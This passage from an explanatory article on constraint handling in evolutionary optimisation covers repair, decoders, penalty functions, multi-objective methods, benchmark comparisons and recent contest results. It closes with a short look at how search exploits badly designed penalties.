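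The (x − 2)² example shows the steps, although GENOCOP III would not need repair there because the constraint, x ≤ 1, is linear. If the search point is 1.8 and the reference point is 0.6, the first attempt is 1.2, which is infeasible, and the second is 0.9, which scores 1.21. If the reference point is 0.2 instead, the first attempt is 1.0, which is feasible and scores 1. The same search point can therefore receive different scores in different generations.

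Michalewicz's comparison of six methods offers some evidence on how useful the linear operators are. The annealing method used them, and its median solution on the eight-variable problem was feasible. That solution had an objective of 8,206, compared with an optimum of about 7,049. Michalewicz attributed the failure of two penalty methods on the same problem to linear constraints.

He thought that staying within the linear constraints had kept the search away from the optimum on the ten-variable problem. However, faster cooling improved the results significantly while the operators still enforced those constraints, so staying within them can't be the whole explanation.

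### Mapping a cube onto the feasible region

Koziel and Michalewicz designed a decoder for real-valued problems with nonlinear constraints. It maps a cube, with one dimension per variable, onto the feasible region. If the region is convex, the decoder uses a single feasible point as a reference. A point 60 per cent of the way from the cube's centre to its surface then maps to the point 60 per cent of the way from the reference point to the region's boundary, in the same direction. The decoder finds the boundary by repeatedly halving a line segment, which takes extra constraint checks.

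If the line leaves the feasible region and enters it again further on, the decoder joins the feasible pieces end to end. Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10. Each piece has length 3, so codes from 0 to 0.5 cover the first and codes from 0.5 to 1 cover the second. Changing the code from 0.47 to 0.49 moves x from 2.82 to 2.94, but changing it from 0.49 to 0.51 moves x from 2.94 to 7.06.

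When feasible regions are separate, a decoder that covers all of them can't preserve locality everywhere. A continuous mapping turns a connected set, such as a cube, into another connected set, so the decoder must have a jump somewhere.

The jump can be useful. If larger numbers are better, as in the original gap example, the score improves all the way from code 0 to code 1, so the gap no longer stops the search. But if the objective differs greatly between the two sides, the score of a candidate next to the jump poorly predicts its neighbours' scores.

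Coello Coello reports that this mapping gave much better results than any other constraint-handling method at the time, although it has an extra parameter whose value the user must find through trial runs. Stochastic ranking later gave better results.

### Penalties, repair and decoders on the knapsack

In 1994 Michalewicz and Arabas compared all three approaches on the 0/1 knapsack problem. *A Comparison of GAs Penalizing Infeasible Solutions and Repairing Infeasible Solutions* (He, Zhou and Yao, 2008) summarises the results for penalties and repair. When the knapsack was small, the penalty methods found no feasible solution in 500 generations and greedy repair did best. When the knapsack could hold half the total weight of the items, a penalty that grew with the logarithm of the excess weight did best.

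The comparison used three penalties: ln(1 + Rv), Rv and (Rv)², where v is the excess weight and R is the highest value per kilogram of any item. In the hiker's problem R is 6, and subtracting each penalty from the value gives:

| Selection | Excess (kg) | Value | Logarithmic | Linear | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, tent, rope | 0 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Lamp, tent, stove | 1 | 53 | 51.1 | 47 | 17 |
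| All four | 4 | 62 | 58.8 | 38 | −514 |

The logarithmic penalty favours packing everything, and the linear penalty still ranks an infeasible selection first, by one point. Only the squared penalty ranks the best feasible selection first.

He and colleagues repeated the penalty and repair tests on 90 knapsack problems, with ten runs each. Without crossover, greedy repair was best on all 90. With crossover, it was best on 84, while the linear and squared penalties were best on three each. These are typical results without crossover for 500 items whose weights and values are unrelated:

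| Method | Small knapsack | Half the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic penalty | nothing feasible | 1,491 |
| Linear penalty | 131 | 3,602 |
| Squared penalty | 157 | 3,533 |
| Random repair | 223 | 3,704 |
| Greedy repair | 491 | 5,082 |

The small knapsack holds 50 units of weight, but a random first candidate contains about half the items and weighs around 3,250. Penalty methods have to remove almost all of these items by mutation before they find a feasible solution, whereas repair removes them immediately.

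Repair also makes it easier to swap an item for a better one. Under a penalty, a candidate that becomes overfull by gaining the new item has to survive selection, and a later mutation has to remove the right old item. Greedy repair makes the removal in the same generation, taking out the item with the lowest value per unit of weight.

Much of greedy repair's advantage comes from using value-to-weight ratios to choose which items to remove. In the larger knapsack, random repair beat the best penalty by only 3 per cent, while greedy repair beat it by 41 per cent. A penalty method that also used these ratios, for example in its mutation, might have come closer to greedy repair.

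The logarithmic penalty's earlier success may have come from counting infeasible solutions. Simões and Costa, using a similar set-up, report a value of 1,055 for this penalty on one 100-item problem. All the items together should be worth about 1,050, and the best selection within half the total weight only about 625, so the 1,055 almost certainly came from an overfull knapsack. Some of their repair figures are also impossibly high, which makes the paper weak evidence. But Mumford also found that a logarithmic penalty produced only infeasible solutions.

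Mumford compared a linear penalty, greedy repair and ordering decoders on problems with two knapsacks, each able to hold half the total weight. She ran each method 30 times with a population of 250. The table shows what percentage of a reference area the solutions covered, so higher is better:

| Method | 100 items | 250 items | 500 items | 750 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | 54.1 | 49.1 | 48.5 | 47.7 |
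| Greedy repair | 55.1 | 50.4 | 49.5 | 48.8 |
| Next-fit decoder | 55.9 | 51.8 | 51.4 | 51.2 |
| First-fit decoder | 56.0 | 52.1 | 51.6 | 51.1 |

The decoders did best on this measure because they found a wider range of trade-offs, but on large problems their individual solutions were often worse. With 750 items, the repair solutions equalled or beat 39 per cent of the first-fit solutions in both knapsacks, while the first-fit solutions equalled or beat only 0.3 per cent of the repair solutions. With a population of 1,000, the repair solutions equalled or beat only 3 per cent of the first-fit solutions, and the first-fit solutions equalled or beat 87 per cent of the repair solutions. The decoders also used a different crossover, which may account for part of the difference.

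Decoders did badly in the earlier study by Michalewicz and Arabas, but those decoders used the ordinal code, which has weak locality. Mumford's decoders worked directly on orderings. Together, the two results suggest that the choice of code matters at least as much as the choice between decoding and repair.

In 2004, Raidl and Gottlieb considered a form of repair the most effective evolutionary method they knew of for knapsack problems with several resource limits. It removes the least promising items and then adds any others that fit.

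### Where repair falls short

A repair procedure works only for the kind of problem it was designed for. Removing enough items always makes an overfull knapsack feasible, but moving a class in a timetable can create a clash elsewhere. Michalewicz notes that for most timetabling and scheduling problems, repairing a candidate may be as hard as solving the original problem.

Repair also biases the search towards the solutions its rule tends to produce. Three of the hiker's selections are too heavy. Greedy repair without a second pass turns two of them into the lamp and tent and the third into the tent and stove, so it never produces the best selection. The search can still find that selection by adding the rope to the lamp and tent.

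Repair, decoders and special operators can't enforce a constraint that nobody wrote down. Suppose the tent and rope together are too bulky for the bag, but the problem specifies only a weight limit. Greedy repair with a second pass still packs both, and the algorithm reports the result as feasible. A penalty function has the same limitation, but a user who believes every candidate is feasible by construction may be less likely to check.

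## Should constraint violation be a separate objective?

Penalty weights, feasibility rules and repair procedures each commit the search to one way of handling the conflict between the objective and the constraints. An algorithm can avoid this by minimising the objective f and the constraint violation v as separate objectives.

It then compares candidates by Pareto dominance, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Here are the four beams from the earlier sections and a new one, E:

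| Beam | Weight (kg) | Violation | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 60 | 0.3 | none |
| A | 80 | 0.1 | none |
| E | 90 | 0.2 | A |
| B | 100 | 0 | none |
| C | 130 | 0 | B |

On a graph with weight on the horizontal axis and violation on the vertical axis, a beam dominates every beam directly above it, directly to its right, or both above and to the right. Beams D, A and B form a descending line from the lightest beam to the lightest safe one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates in the whole search space that no other candidate dominates.

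A linear penalty ranks one of these three beams first, depending on R, but it can miss beams that dominance would keep. If beam A weighed 90 kilograms, it would beat B only if R were below 100 and D only if R were above 150, so no value of R would rank it first. Dominance would still keep A, because no other beam would dominate it.

Keeping every non-dominated candidate solves the original gap example without a weight. The search picks a stored candidate at random, moves it by 1, and keeps the result unless a stored candidate dominates it. It then deletes any stored candidates that the new one dominates or ties with. From 3 it can move to 4, then 5, 6 and 7, and it ends up storing 10, 11 and 12, of which 10 is the best feasible candidate. In the modified example, where a rising penalty led from 5 to 8 and then to 11, the same search explores in both directions from 5. It finds the best feasible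 candidate, 3, in seven runs out of eight, and then keeps it.

### One extra objective or several

The user can add the total violation as a single objective or make each constraint a separate objective. Only the total requires putting the constraints on a common scale.

Dominance becomes less informative as the number of objectives grows. Suppose two candidates violate every constraint and their values are unrelated. With two objectives, one candidate dominates the other half of the time. With six objectives (the original and five constraints), this happens only about 3 per cent of the time, so most comparisons have no winner. *The COMOGA Method* (Surry and Radcliffe, 1997) therefore recommends combining constraints that share a unit.

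### Switching between cost and constraints

COMOGA (Constrained Optimisation by Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithms) ranks each candidate by how many others dominate it on the constraints alone. For each selection, it compares candidates by objective with probability p, and otherwise by constraint rank. If they tie, it uses the other measure. Stochastic ranking later used a similar random choice with a fixed probability, but COMOGA adjusts p to keep a target share of the population feasible. If too few candidates are feasible, it multiplies p by 1 − ε. If too many are, it multiplies 1 − p by the same factor. With ε = 0.1, a p of 0.5 would fall to 0.45 or rise to 0.55.

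Surry and Radcliffe tested COMOGA on a real gas network with 25 pipes, each available in six sizes. The design had to minimise cost while keeping the pressure high enough at every node and giving each pipe an upstream pipe at least as wide. A penalty function for the two constraints had six settings, and small changes to them often produced runs with no feasible network. COMOGA consistently found the same best network as the well-tuned penalty, with similar computation, but was much less sensitive to its settings and so needed less tuning.

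They also ran an untuned version on the five problems from Michalewicz's comparison of six methods, ten times each. The table gives median results, with the earlier method that did best on each problem:

| Problem | Optimum | Earlier method | COMOGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 variables | −15 | −15.000 | −14.996 |
| 8 variables | 7,049.331 | 8,206.151 | 7,556.85 |
| 7 variables | 680.630 | 680.718 | 680.690 |
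| 5 variables, 3 equalities | 0.054 | 0.064 | 0.205 |
| 10 variables | 24.306 | 26.905 | 24.509 |

COMOGA was the only method to find a feasible solution in every run on every problem. It did badly on the problem with equality constraints, where a tolerance of 0.001 left a very thin feasible region. The quality of the final solution depended heavily on where the population first entered that region. Deb's rules later gave better medians on the eight-variable and ten-variable problems, though in a different genetic algorithm.

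### Subpopulations and tournaments

Coello Coello's first method of this kind gives each constraint its own part of the population. It resembles VEGA, the vector evaluated genetic algorithm that Schaffer introduced in 1985, which selects a share of the population by each objective in turn. With m constraints, there are m + 1 subpopulations. One selects by the objective alone. Coello Coello and Mezura Montes (2002), in *Constraint-handling in genetic algorithms through the use of dominance-based tournament selection*, describe how each of the others scores a candidate:

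- If the candidate breaks that subpopulation's constraint, its score depends on the size of the violation.
- If it meets that constraint but breaks others, its score depends on how many it breaks.
- If it is feasible, its score is its objective value.

Once most candidates are feasible, all the subpopulations therefore optimise the objective. But the formula mixes scales. In the stress subpopulation, a beam that exceeds the stress limit by 10 per cent scores −0.1 (higher is better), while a beam that meets it and breaks only the deflection limit scores −1, so selection would favour the beam that breaks the stress limit. Measuring stress in pascals would reverse the order, so the method still depends on units. Coello Coello and Mezura Montes report good results on several problems but say the method needed relatively many evaluations.

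Their own method uses tournaments between two candidates. If at least one is feasible, the algorithm applies Deb's rules. If both are infeasible, it compares each with a sample of about ten others on the constraints alone. If members of the sample dominate only one candidate, the other wins. Otherwise, the one with the smaller total violation wins. In one selection in a hundred, the algorithm instead picks the winner at random to preserve variety.

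This tournament never weighs the objective against the violation, so it is closer to Deb's rules than to a search for trade-offs. If every satisfied constraint counts as zero, any feasible candidate in the sample dominates both of the infeasible candidates being compared, so total violation decides between them, as under Deb's third rule. When half the population is feasible, a sample of ten lacks a feasible candidate only about once in 1,000 draws. The dominance check therefore matters mainly before the search has found the feasible region. Coello Coello and Mezura Montes tested the method on problems including a welded beam and a pressure vessel, with 80,000 evaluations per run, and concluded that it was a viable alternative to penalties.

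Ray, Tai and Seow, in *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, judge dominance separately on the objectives and on the constraints, and choose mates to improve candidates that are weak in either. Coello Coello and Mezura Montes considered this method much more complicated than plain dominance.

### Keeping some infeasible candidates on purpose

In *Infeasibility Driven Evolutionary Algorithm (IDEA) for Engineering Design Optimization*, Singh, Isaacs and colleagues (2008) add one objective based on how a candidate's constraint violation compares with the rest of the population's. IDEA also reserves a small share of the population for infeasible candidates. They report that it converged faster than NSGA-II because it approached the constraint boundary from both sides.

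IDEA also returns designs that only just break a constraint. For the beam, an engineer might learn that relaxing the stress limit by 2 per cent would save 3 kilograms. Singh, Asafuddoula and Ray (2014) point out in *Solving problems with a mix of hard and soft constraints* that such designs are useful only if the constraint is soft, meaning that the user could accept a small violation. A limit set by law or physics must not be broken, however much weight that would save.

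### Most of the front is not the answer

A user who needs a feasible solution wants only one end of the Pareto front. In the (x − 2)² example, where x may not exceed 1, every x from 1 to 2 is on the front. If 100 candidates are evenly spread along it, only one is the solution, and about 90 violate the constraint by more than 0.1. If each constraint has its own objective, the unwanted part grows quickly with the number of constraints. Dividing each of five violations into ten levels gives 100,000 combinations, and only one has all five at the lowest level.

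Dominance also gives the search no direction along the front. A candidate at x = 1.5 has an objective of 0.25 and a violation of 0.5. Moving to 1.4 gives 0.36 and 0.4, while moving to 1.6 gives 0.16 and 0.6. None of the three dominates another, so dominance alone never favours moving towards x = 1, whereas a linear penalty with R = 3 always does.

In two papers, Runarsson and Yao argued against treating constraint violation as a separate objective. In *Evolutionary search and constraint violations* (2003), they used an artificial test function to show that different penalties bias the search in different ways, and that a separate objective can remove the bias. They then compared this approach with a standard penalty on common benchmark problems and concluded that the multi-objective approach was neither efficient nor effective in practice.

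Their follow-up, *Search biases in constrained evolutionary optimization* (2005), reports more extensive experiments and introduces an improved evolution strategy that also moves candidates along the differences between other candidates. It concludes more mildly that the unbiased approach "may not be as effective as one may have assumed".

The more favourable result from While and Hingston came from two very simple test problems. Benchmark problems with many variables are a better guide to how much effort goes into searching an unwanted part of the front.

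### Restoring the bias

The objection applies to an unbiased search, but most practical methods are biased towards feasibility. COMOGA lowers p when too few candidates are feasible, the dominance tournament puts feasible candidates first, and IDEA limits the share of infeasible candidates. *A Generic Framework for Constrained Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms* (Venkatraman and Yen, 2005) describes an algorithm that minimises only violation until it finds a feasible candidate, and then treats the objective and violation as two objectives.

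This answers the objection but gives up the original advantage, because the user must now choose a target share of feasible candidates, a quota of infeasible ones or a point at which to change phases, instead of a penalty weight. Like the unit-free settings of adaptive penalties, these are easier to carry over to a new problem than R. A feasibility-first bias can also be too strong. Deb himself later co-wrote *Balancing Survival of Feasible and Infeasible Solutions in Constraint Evolutionary Optimization Algorithms* (Lu, Deb and Singh, 2018).

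Adding more objectives doesn't necessarily restore the bias. *Multi-objective Differential Evolution with Helper Functions for Constrained Optimization* (2015) adds a score based on Deb's rules and several penalised scores with different weights. But if one candidate is at least as good as another on both f and v, it is also at least as good on all these scores, so the extra objectives leave the dominance relation and the Pareto front unchanged. They can affect the search only if the algorithm also uses the scores in another way, such as keeping the best candidate on each.

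### Where a second objective provably helps

Qian, Yu and Zhou (2015), in *On Constrained Boolean Pareto Optimization*, proved that searching through the unwanted part of the front can be the quickest way to reach the solution. They compared two simple algorithms that flip each bit of a candidate with probability 1/n, where n is the number of bits. One keeps a single candidate and uses a penalty large enough to rank feasible candidates above infeasible ones. The other stores every non-dominated candidate it has found, much like the whole-number search above.

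Suppose the town that needs fire stations has ten districts. A central station costs 20 and covers all of them, while ten local stations cost 1 each and cover one district each. The best plan is the ten local stations. If the penalty search's current plan has only the central station, it rejects adding any local station because that raises the cost, and it can't remove the central station without leaving districts uncovered. To reach the best plan, it must flip all 11 bits at once, which has a chance of about 1 in 285 billion per attempt.

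The two-objective search also stores the empty plan, which costs nothing and covers no districts. From there it can add local stations one at a time, because each new plan is the cheapest for its number of uncovered districts. On average, it finds the best plan in fewer than 800 evaluations.

The proofs follow the same route, from the empty selection through increasingly complete ones. For minimum-cost coverage, the class of problems to which this example belongs, the two-objective method finds a solution within a known factor of the optimum in expected polynomial time, if the number of different coverage levels is itself polynomial. The penalty method needs exponential time in the worst case. For minimum matroid optimisation, which includes finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, the worst-case bounds are

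- two objectives: at most of order r n (log n + log w + r)
- penalty: at least of order r² n (log n + log w)

where w is the largest weight and r is the number of elements in a complete solution. The two-objective method is therefore faster by a factor of at least the smaller of r and log n + log w, up to a constant.

Despite these results, a penalty method may still work well if its weight is well chosen. In the fire station example, any R between 1 and 2 per uncovered district lets the penalty search drop the central station and then add the local ones. The two-objective method also stores many candidates while the penalty method stores one, so a penalty method with a varied population might do better than the proofs suggest.

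*Subset Selection by Pareto Optimization* (Qian and colleagues, 2015) applied the same idea to choosing a small set of variables for a regression. The method matched the best guarantee then known for how close the result comes to the optimum, and in experiments it did better than greedy selection and convex relaxation.

The rest of the front is also useful when the limit may change. *3-Objective Pareto Optimization for Problems with Chance Constraints* (2023) studies problems with uncertain costs, where a cost bound must hold with a required probability. A single run eventually stores an optimal solution for every limit on the number of selected elements and every required probability from 50 per cent to just below 100 per cent. *Multitask Pareto Optimization for Monotone Submodular Problems with Dynamic Constraints* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to several problems solved together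 while their limits rise or fall. It gives tighter bounds than treating each change as a new problem.

These theorems concern problems with clear practical uses, but much of the runtime theory for multi-objective algorithms does not. *On the Problem Characteristics of Multi-objective Pseudo-Boolean Functions in Runtime Analysis* (2025) finds that the usual test functions are highly artificial. In one of them, every candidate is on the Pareto front, and in several others the front is a straight line. An algorithm that spreads its candidates evenly along a straight front may do much worse on a curved one.

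### Problems with several objectives of their own

Some users want a whole Pareto front anyway, but only of feasible solutions, such as the best trade-offs between weight and stiffness among safe beams. Rahimi and colleagues found in 2022 that constraint handling had received much less attention for these multi-objective problems than for problems with a single objective.

*Two-Archive Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multi-Objective Optimization* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) keeps two sets of candidate solutions. One set moves towards the feasible front, while the other preserves variety and explores areas the first has neglected, including infeasible ones. *A fitness assignment method* describes ISDE+c, which returns to a single population and a single score that combines violation, the objectives and a measure of crowding. The paper argues that earlier single scores struggled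 to account for all three at once, the same difficulty that led researchers to separate violation from the objective.

The size of the violation may matter less than expected. *Do We Really Need to Use Constraint Violation* (Li, Li and Li, 2022) replaced the amount of violation with a fixed value in four widely used algorithms, so that they could distinguish only feasible candidates from infeasible ones. Performance on synthetic and real-world benchmarks did not change significantly. This conflicts with Richardson and colleagues' advice to base penalties on the distance from feasibility. One possible reason is that algorithms built to preserve variety depend less on the amount of violation to guide them into the feasible region. The advice probably still matters when feasible candidates are extremely rare.

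## Which method performs best in tests?

Most of the comparisons so far test one new method against one or two older ones, often in different algorithms. In 2002 Coello Coello published a wider test of seven methods on three problems, with 30 runs for each combination.

### Seven methods on three problems

The first problem, which comes from Himmelblau, has five variables and six nonlinear inequality constraints. The other two are to minimise the cost of a welded beam and of a cylindrical pressure vessel. Five of the methods were standard penalties: static levels, the Joines-Houck schedule, annealing, Bean and Hadj-Alouane's adaptive rule and the death penalty. The other two were Coello Coello's own, the coevolved weights from an earlier section and a method based on dominance. These are the mean results (lower is better):

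| Method | Himmelblau | Welded beam | Pressure vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | −30,446 | 2.97 | 6,656 |
| Dynamic | −30,540 | 3.16 | 6,692 |
| Annealing | −30,442 | 2.95 | 6,661 |
| Adaptive | −30,448 | 2.99 | 6,690 |
| Death penalty | −30,429 | 3.12 | 6,617 |
| Coevolved weights | −30,984 | 1.77 | 6,294 |
| Dominance | −30,863 | 1.92 | 6,264 |

Coevolved weights gave the best results on the first two problems, but they used 900,000 evaluations per run, compared with 5,000 for every other method. On the pressure vessel problem, the standard penalties needed 2.5 million evaluations to become competitive, while the dominance method outperformed them with 50,000.

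The two leading methods also ran in different genetic algorithms from the five standard penalties, with different encodings and a different kind of mutation. The standard penalties shared an algorithm that used binary strings, which had worked badly for Deb on a welded beam even without a penalty weight. These differences may account for much of the two methods' lead, since the dominance method reached a mean of 1.92 on the beam with no more evaluations than the standard penalties.

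The comparison among the five standard penalties is fairer, and their results hardly differ. The death penalty had a better mean than the dynamic penalty on the welded beam, and the best mean of the five on the pressure vessel. But the standard deviation between runs on the pressure vessel was 320 to 360, so the gap of 75 between the best and worst means could easily be due to chance. Only the dynamic penalty's lead over the death penalty on Himmelblau's problem comes close to statistical significance.

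The units may explain why the death penalty did about as well as the other methods on the welded beam. The paper gives the shear limit as 13,600 pounds per square inch. If the program used the constraint in that form, a beam that exceeded the limit by 1 per cent had a violation of 136, which is 18,496 when squared. With a static weight of 50, that adds about 925,000 to a cost of 2 or 3. Even in its first generation, the dynamic penalty would add about 4,600. Every overstressed beam would then rank behind every safe one under all five methods. Rahimi and colleagues list a low success rate among the death penalty's consequences, but this test could hardly have revealed that problem if the alternatives were just as severe.

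The test was also unfair to two of the methods. In the adaptive rule, Coello Coello set β₁, the factor that lowers the weight R, to 1.0. Dividing by 1 changes nothing, so R could rise from its starting value of 100 but never fall. The annealing method lowered its temperature every 20 generations. With the usual tenfold cuts, a run of 100 generations would end at a temperature of 0.0001, which is 100 times the intended 0.000001.

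### Two different welded beams

The costs in this test can't be compared with those in Deb's, where the best known design cost 2.38, because Coello Coello used a different formula for shear stress. That formula doubles the weld's calculated resistance to twisting. The 2.38 design has a shear stress of almost exactly 13,600, the limit, under Deb's formula but only about 7,900 under Coello Coello's, which leaves room to make the weld smaller and cheaper.

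Coello Coello's version also has two extra constraints, a minimum weld thickness and a maximum cost of 5, but these can't lower the best cost. The paper still lists its results beside 2.43 from Deb's early genetic algorithm and 2.39 from geometric programming, and concludes that every genetic algorithm beat the mathematical programming methods on this problem. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the older methods apparently solved the harder version.

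### Does any method win throughout?

In the 1996 comparison that led Michalewicz and Schoenauer to recommend the static penalty, no method performed best throughout. Coello Coello considers the tests on their eleven functions inconclusive, and advises starting with a simple static or dynamic penalty and trying something more elaborate only if the results are poor or the search requires too much computation.

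It would help to know which features of a problem make it hard. Michalewicz looked for such features in the comparison of six methods on five problems, and found that none of them predicted difficulty by itself:

| Problem | Feasible share of search space | Constraints | Active at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 variables | 0.0111% | 9 linear | 6 |
| 8 variables | 0.0010% | 3 linear, 3 nonlinear | 6 |
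| 7 variables | 0.5121% | 4 nonlinear | 2 |
| 5 variables | practically 0 | 3 equalities | 3 |
| 10 variables | 0.0003% | 3 linear, 5 nonlinear | 6 |

The ten-variable problem has a smaller feasible share than the eight-variable one and just as many active constraints, yet most methods got much closer to its optimum. Michalewicz suspected that the shape of the objective function and the layout of the feasible region matter more than any of these measures, but users rarely know either in advance.

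The starting population can matter as much as the method. When Michalewicz gave Powell and Skolnick's method a feasible first generation, it produced the best results of any method on the ten-variable problem. On the eight-variable problem, where it had previously settled on an infeasible solution, it did about as well as rejection did from a feasible start.

Evaluation counts can also understate how much computation a method needs. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello point out that the published results for the decoder that maps a cube onto the feasible region included only evaluations of the objective, not the considerable work of decoding.

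### Test suites and contests

In the early 1990s, researchers tended to test their methods on problems of their own choosing. Michalewicz found that this made results hard to compare, and assembled five problems as a common set. The set grew to 11 functions and then to the 13 that Runarsson and Yao used, known as g01 to g13. *Problem Definitions and Evaluation Criteria for the CEC 2006 Special Session* (Liang, Runarsson and colleagues, 2006) set the rules for that year's contest at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC). Inventors of both stochastic ranking and the feasibility rules helped write it.

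A fixed set of test functions makes it hard to isolate the effect of one feature, because the functions differ in several ways. Coello Coello describes a test-problem generator by Michalewicz and colleagues that avoids this problem. The user can adjust the number of variables, local optima and constraints, the size and connectedness of the feasible region, and the roughness of the objective. For example, the user could split the feasible region into more pieces while keeping its total size the same, and see which methods begin to fail.

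The contests moved to larger problems, as in the 2010 set, and then to more realistic ones. Suganthan's *Special Session & Competitions on Real-World Single Objective Constrained Optimization* announced a 2020 contest on problems from real applications. The 2025 contest had 28 problems with 30 variables each, and allowed every entry 25 runs of 600,000 evaluations per problem. The 2026 call from Zhengzhou University's Computational Intelligence Laboratory again included a single-objective constrained track, along with three other tracks.

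These budgets are generous by engineering standards. If each evaluation were a one-minute simulation, a single run would take more than a year.

### How the contests rank entries

*DE-2LS* sets out the 2026 rules, which compare every run on a problem with every other run on that problem. Four algorithms with 25 runs each give 4,950 pairs per problem. In each pair, the better run under Deb's rules gets the accuracy point, with the objective measured as an error, its distance from the best known value. If the two results are equal to within a small tolerance, each run gets half a point.

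A second comparison is based on speed. For two feasible runs, the target is the worse of the two final results, and the run that reached it first wins. Suppose run A ends with an error of 0.1 and run B with 0.3. Run A wins on accuracy, but if B reached 0.3 after 100,000 evaluations and A reached it after 150,000, B wins on speed. For pairs with at least one infeasible result, the target is a level of constraint violation instead.

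The choice of scoring rules can decide the contest, as the 2025 results show. Tao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RDEx-CSOP*, describe their winning entry and give the scores of all four algorithms in the released comparison. That year's rules had a separate category for constraints:

| Algorithm | Speed | Accuracy | Constraints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDEx-CSOP | 44,437 | 3,440 | 5,803.5 | 53,680.5 |
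| RDEx | 39,695.5 | 3,730.5 | 5,729 | 49,155 |
| UDE-III | 22,368.5 | 3,093 | 5,083.5 | 30,545 |
| CL-SRDE | 19,673 | 3,245.5 | 5,887 | 28,805.5 |

The winner got 83 per cent of its points for speed. Without those points, RDEx would have come first with 9,459.5 points, ahead of RDEx-CSOP with 9,243.5. Tao and colleagues found no significant difference between the four algorithms in the quality of their final solutions (p = 0.41), but a very clear difference in how quickly they reached their targets.

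As in the 1990s, the ranking changed from problem to problem. On problem 16, UDE-III reached 0 in every run, while the winner averaged 19.9. On problem 18, the winner scored 36.5 in every run and UDE-III averaged about 8,000.

### What the winner does with constraints

RDEx-CSOP is a differential evolution algorithm that uses the epsilon comparison, under which candidates with violations up to ε compete on their objectives alone. Takahama and Sakai's main version lowered ε on a fixed schedule, but Tao and colleagues reset it in every generation from the violations in the current population, so that a planned share of the candidates falls within the tolerance. The share is

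0.8 × (1 − t)²

where t is the fraction of the evaluation budget already used. It starts at 80 per cent, falls to 20 per cent halfway through the run and to about 3 per cent when t is 0.8. After that, ε is zero.

Because ε depends on the population, the user doesn't need to choose a starting level or match it to the units of the total violation. ε shrinks as the population moves closer to the feasible region, and it can reach zero before the planned time if many candidates are already feasible.

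The epsilon comparison was part of the best entries in these contests in 2006 and 2010, and *DE-2LS* lists algorithms that use versions of it among the leading constrained algorithms of 2017 and 2024. But contests rank whole algorithms, and the epsilon comparison alone can't explain RDEx-CSOP's win in 2025. UDE-III, the 2024 algorithm on that list, also used an epsilon comparison and finished far behind RDEx-CSOP that year.

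*DE-2LS* offers further evidence that the rest of the algorithm matters. It keeps the RDEx framework and its epsilon comparison unchanged and adds only a local search late in the run, which moves one variable at a time and halves the step when no move helps. In its designers' tests under the 2026 rules, it scored 5.58 per cent higher than RDEx in a direct comparison.

### Letting a program choose

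If the best method depends on the problem, a program might learn to choose it. *Reinforcement Learning-assisted Constraint Relaxation for Constrained Expensive Optimization* (2026) introduces such a program, RLECEO, for problems where each evaluation takes a lot of time or resources. Differential evolution does the searching, and a controller uses the state of the search to set a separate tolerance ε for each constraint. The controller learns by trial and error on a varied set of training problems, then applies the same policy to new ones, so most of the trial and error doesn't use up evaluations of the user's own problem.

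Separate tolerances give the controller more freedom than a single limit on total violation. If a beam's deflection limit is easy to meet and its stress limit is hard, the controller can enforce the first early and relax only the second. Setting a schedule for each tolerance by hand would be tedious. The controller in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Component Auto-Configuration of Differential Evolution Algorithm for Constrained Optimization* switches between whole constraint-handling methods instead.

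Other researchers use language models to design part of the algorithm. *Large Language Model Assisted Automated Algorithm Generation and Evolution via Meta-black-box optimization* (2025) describes a system in which language models write the update rules of a constrained evolutionary algorithm without human involvement. The resulting algorithms outperformed existing hand-designed ones. But an update rule governs how an algorithm produces new candidates, so the improvement may come from better variation rather than better constraint handling. *LLM4CMO* (2025) uses language models to design algorithms for constrained problems with several objectives.

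The no free lunch theorems, which Coello Coello cites, limit how general such a system can be. They show that no search method is better than another when averaged over all possible problems. A method can do better on one kind of problem only by exploiting features of that kind. A trained controller learns these features from its training problems, so its advantage may shrink or disappear on problems that don't resemble them.

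### Matching the method to the problem

The table below lists a method to try first for some common problem features. Many problems have several of these features, and the evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others.

| Feature of the problem | Try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible candidates are easy to find | A simple penalty, or rejection | Rejection kept up with four other penalties in Coello Coello's tests, but did poorly in Michalewicz's even from a feasible start. |
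| The feasible region is tiny and no feasible candidate is known | Deb's rules, or COMOGA | Rejection from a random start failed on four of Michalewicz's five problems. COMOGA found a feasible solution in every run on all five. |
| There are equality constraints | The epsilon comparison, with a shrinking tolerance | Takahama and Sakai reached the same solution in every run on four such problems, with the help of gradient steps. An evolution strategy based on Deb's rules found nothing feasible on five problems with four or more equalities. |
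| The optimum probably lies on the boundary | Stochastic ranking, with P near 0.45 | Runarsson and Yao got worse results on six of 13 problems when feasible candidates always ranked first, and about the same on the rest. |
| The feasible region is in separate pieces | Stochastic ranking, or violation as a second objective | Always ranking feasible candidates first did worse on g12, whose region consists of many spheres. Most other evidence comes from small constructed examples. |
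| The objective is slow to compute but the constraints are quick to check | Deb's rules, or rejection | Neither needs the objective value of an infeasible candidate. |
| Objective and constraints come from the same slow simulation | An augmented Lagrangian with surrogate models | Surrogates cured some of the failures that Dufossé and Hansen found. Coevolved weights are a poor choice, since they used 180 times as many evaluations as the other methods on two of Coello Coello's problems. |
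| Infeasible candidates are easy to repair | Greedy repair | It was best on at least 84 of 90 knapsack problems in tests by He and colleagues, with or without crossover. |

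## How did evolutionary search exploit badly designed penalties?

If an unsafe beam or a useless program has the best score, selection favours it, and a more capable algorithm only finds it sooner. Researchers have documented such failures since the 1990s, and many result from one of two mistakes.

Search can exploit a penalty whose weight R is wrong, even when the algorithm measures the violation correctly. Beam A from the earlier sections exceeds its stress limit by 10 per cent, but it beats the safe beam B at any R below 200 because the penalty is smaller than A's advantage on the objective.

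When a constraint is misstated, the violation is calculated incorrectly. Suppose the stress limit is 200 megapascals, but someone types 220. Beam A, at 220 megapascals, then has zero violation and a penalty of R × 0. It therefore beats beam B at every R, and raising R only enforces the wrong limit more strictly.

### A false optimum

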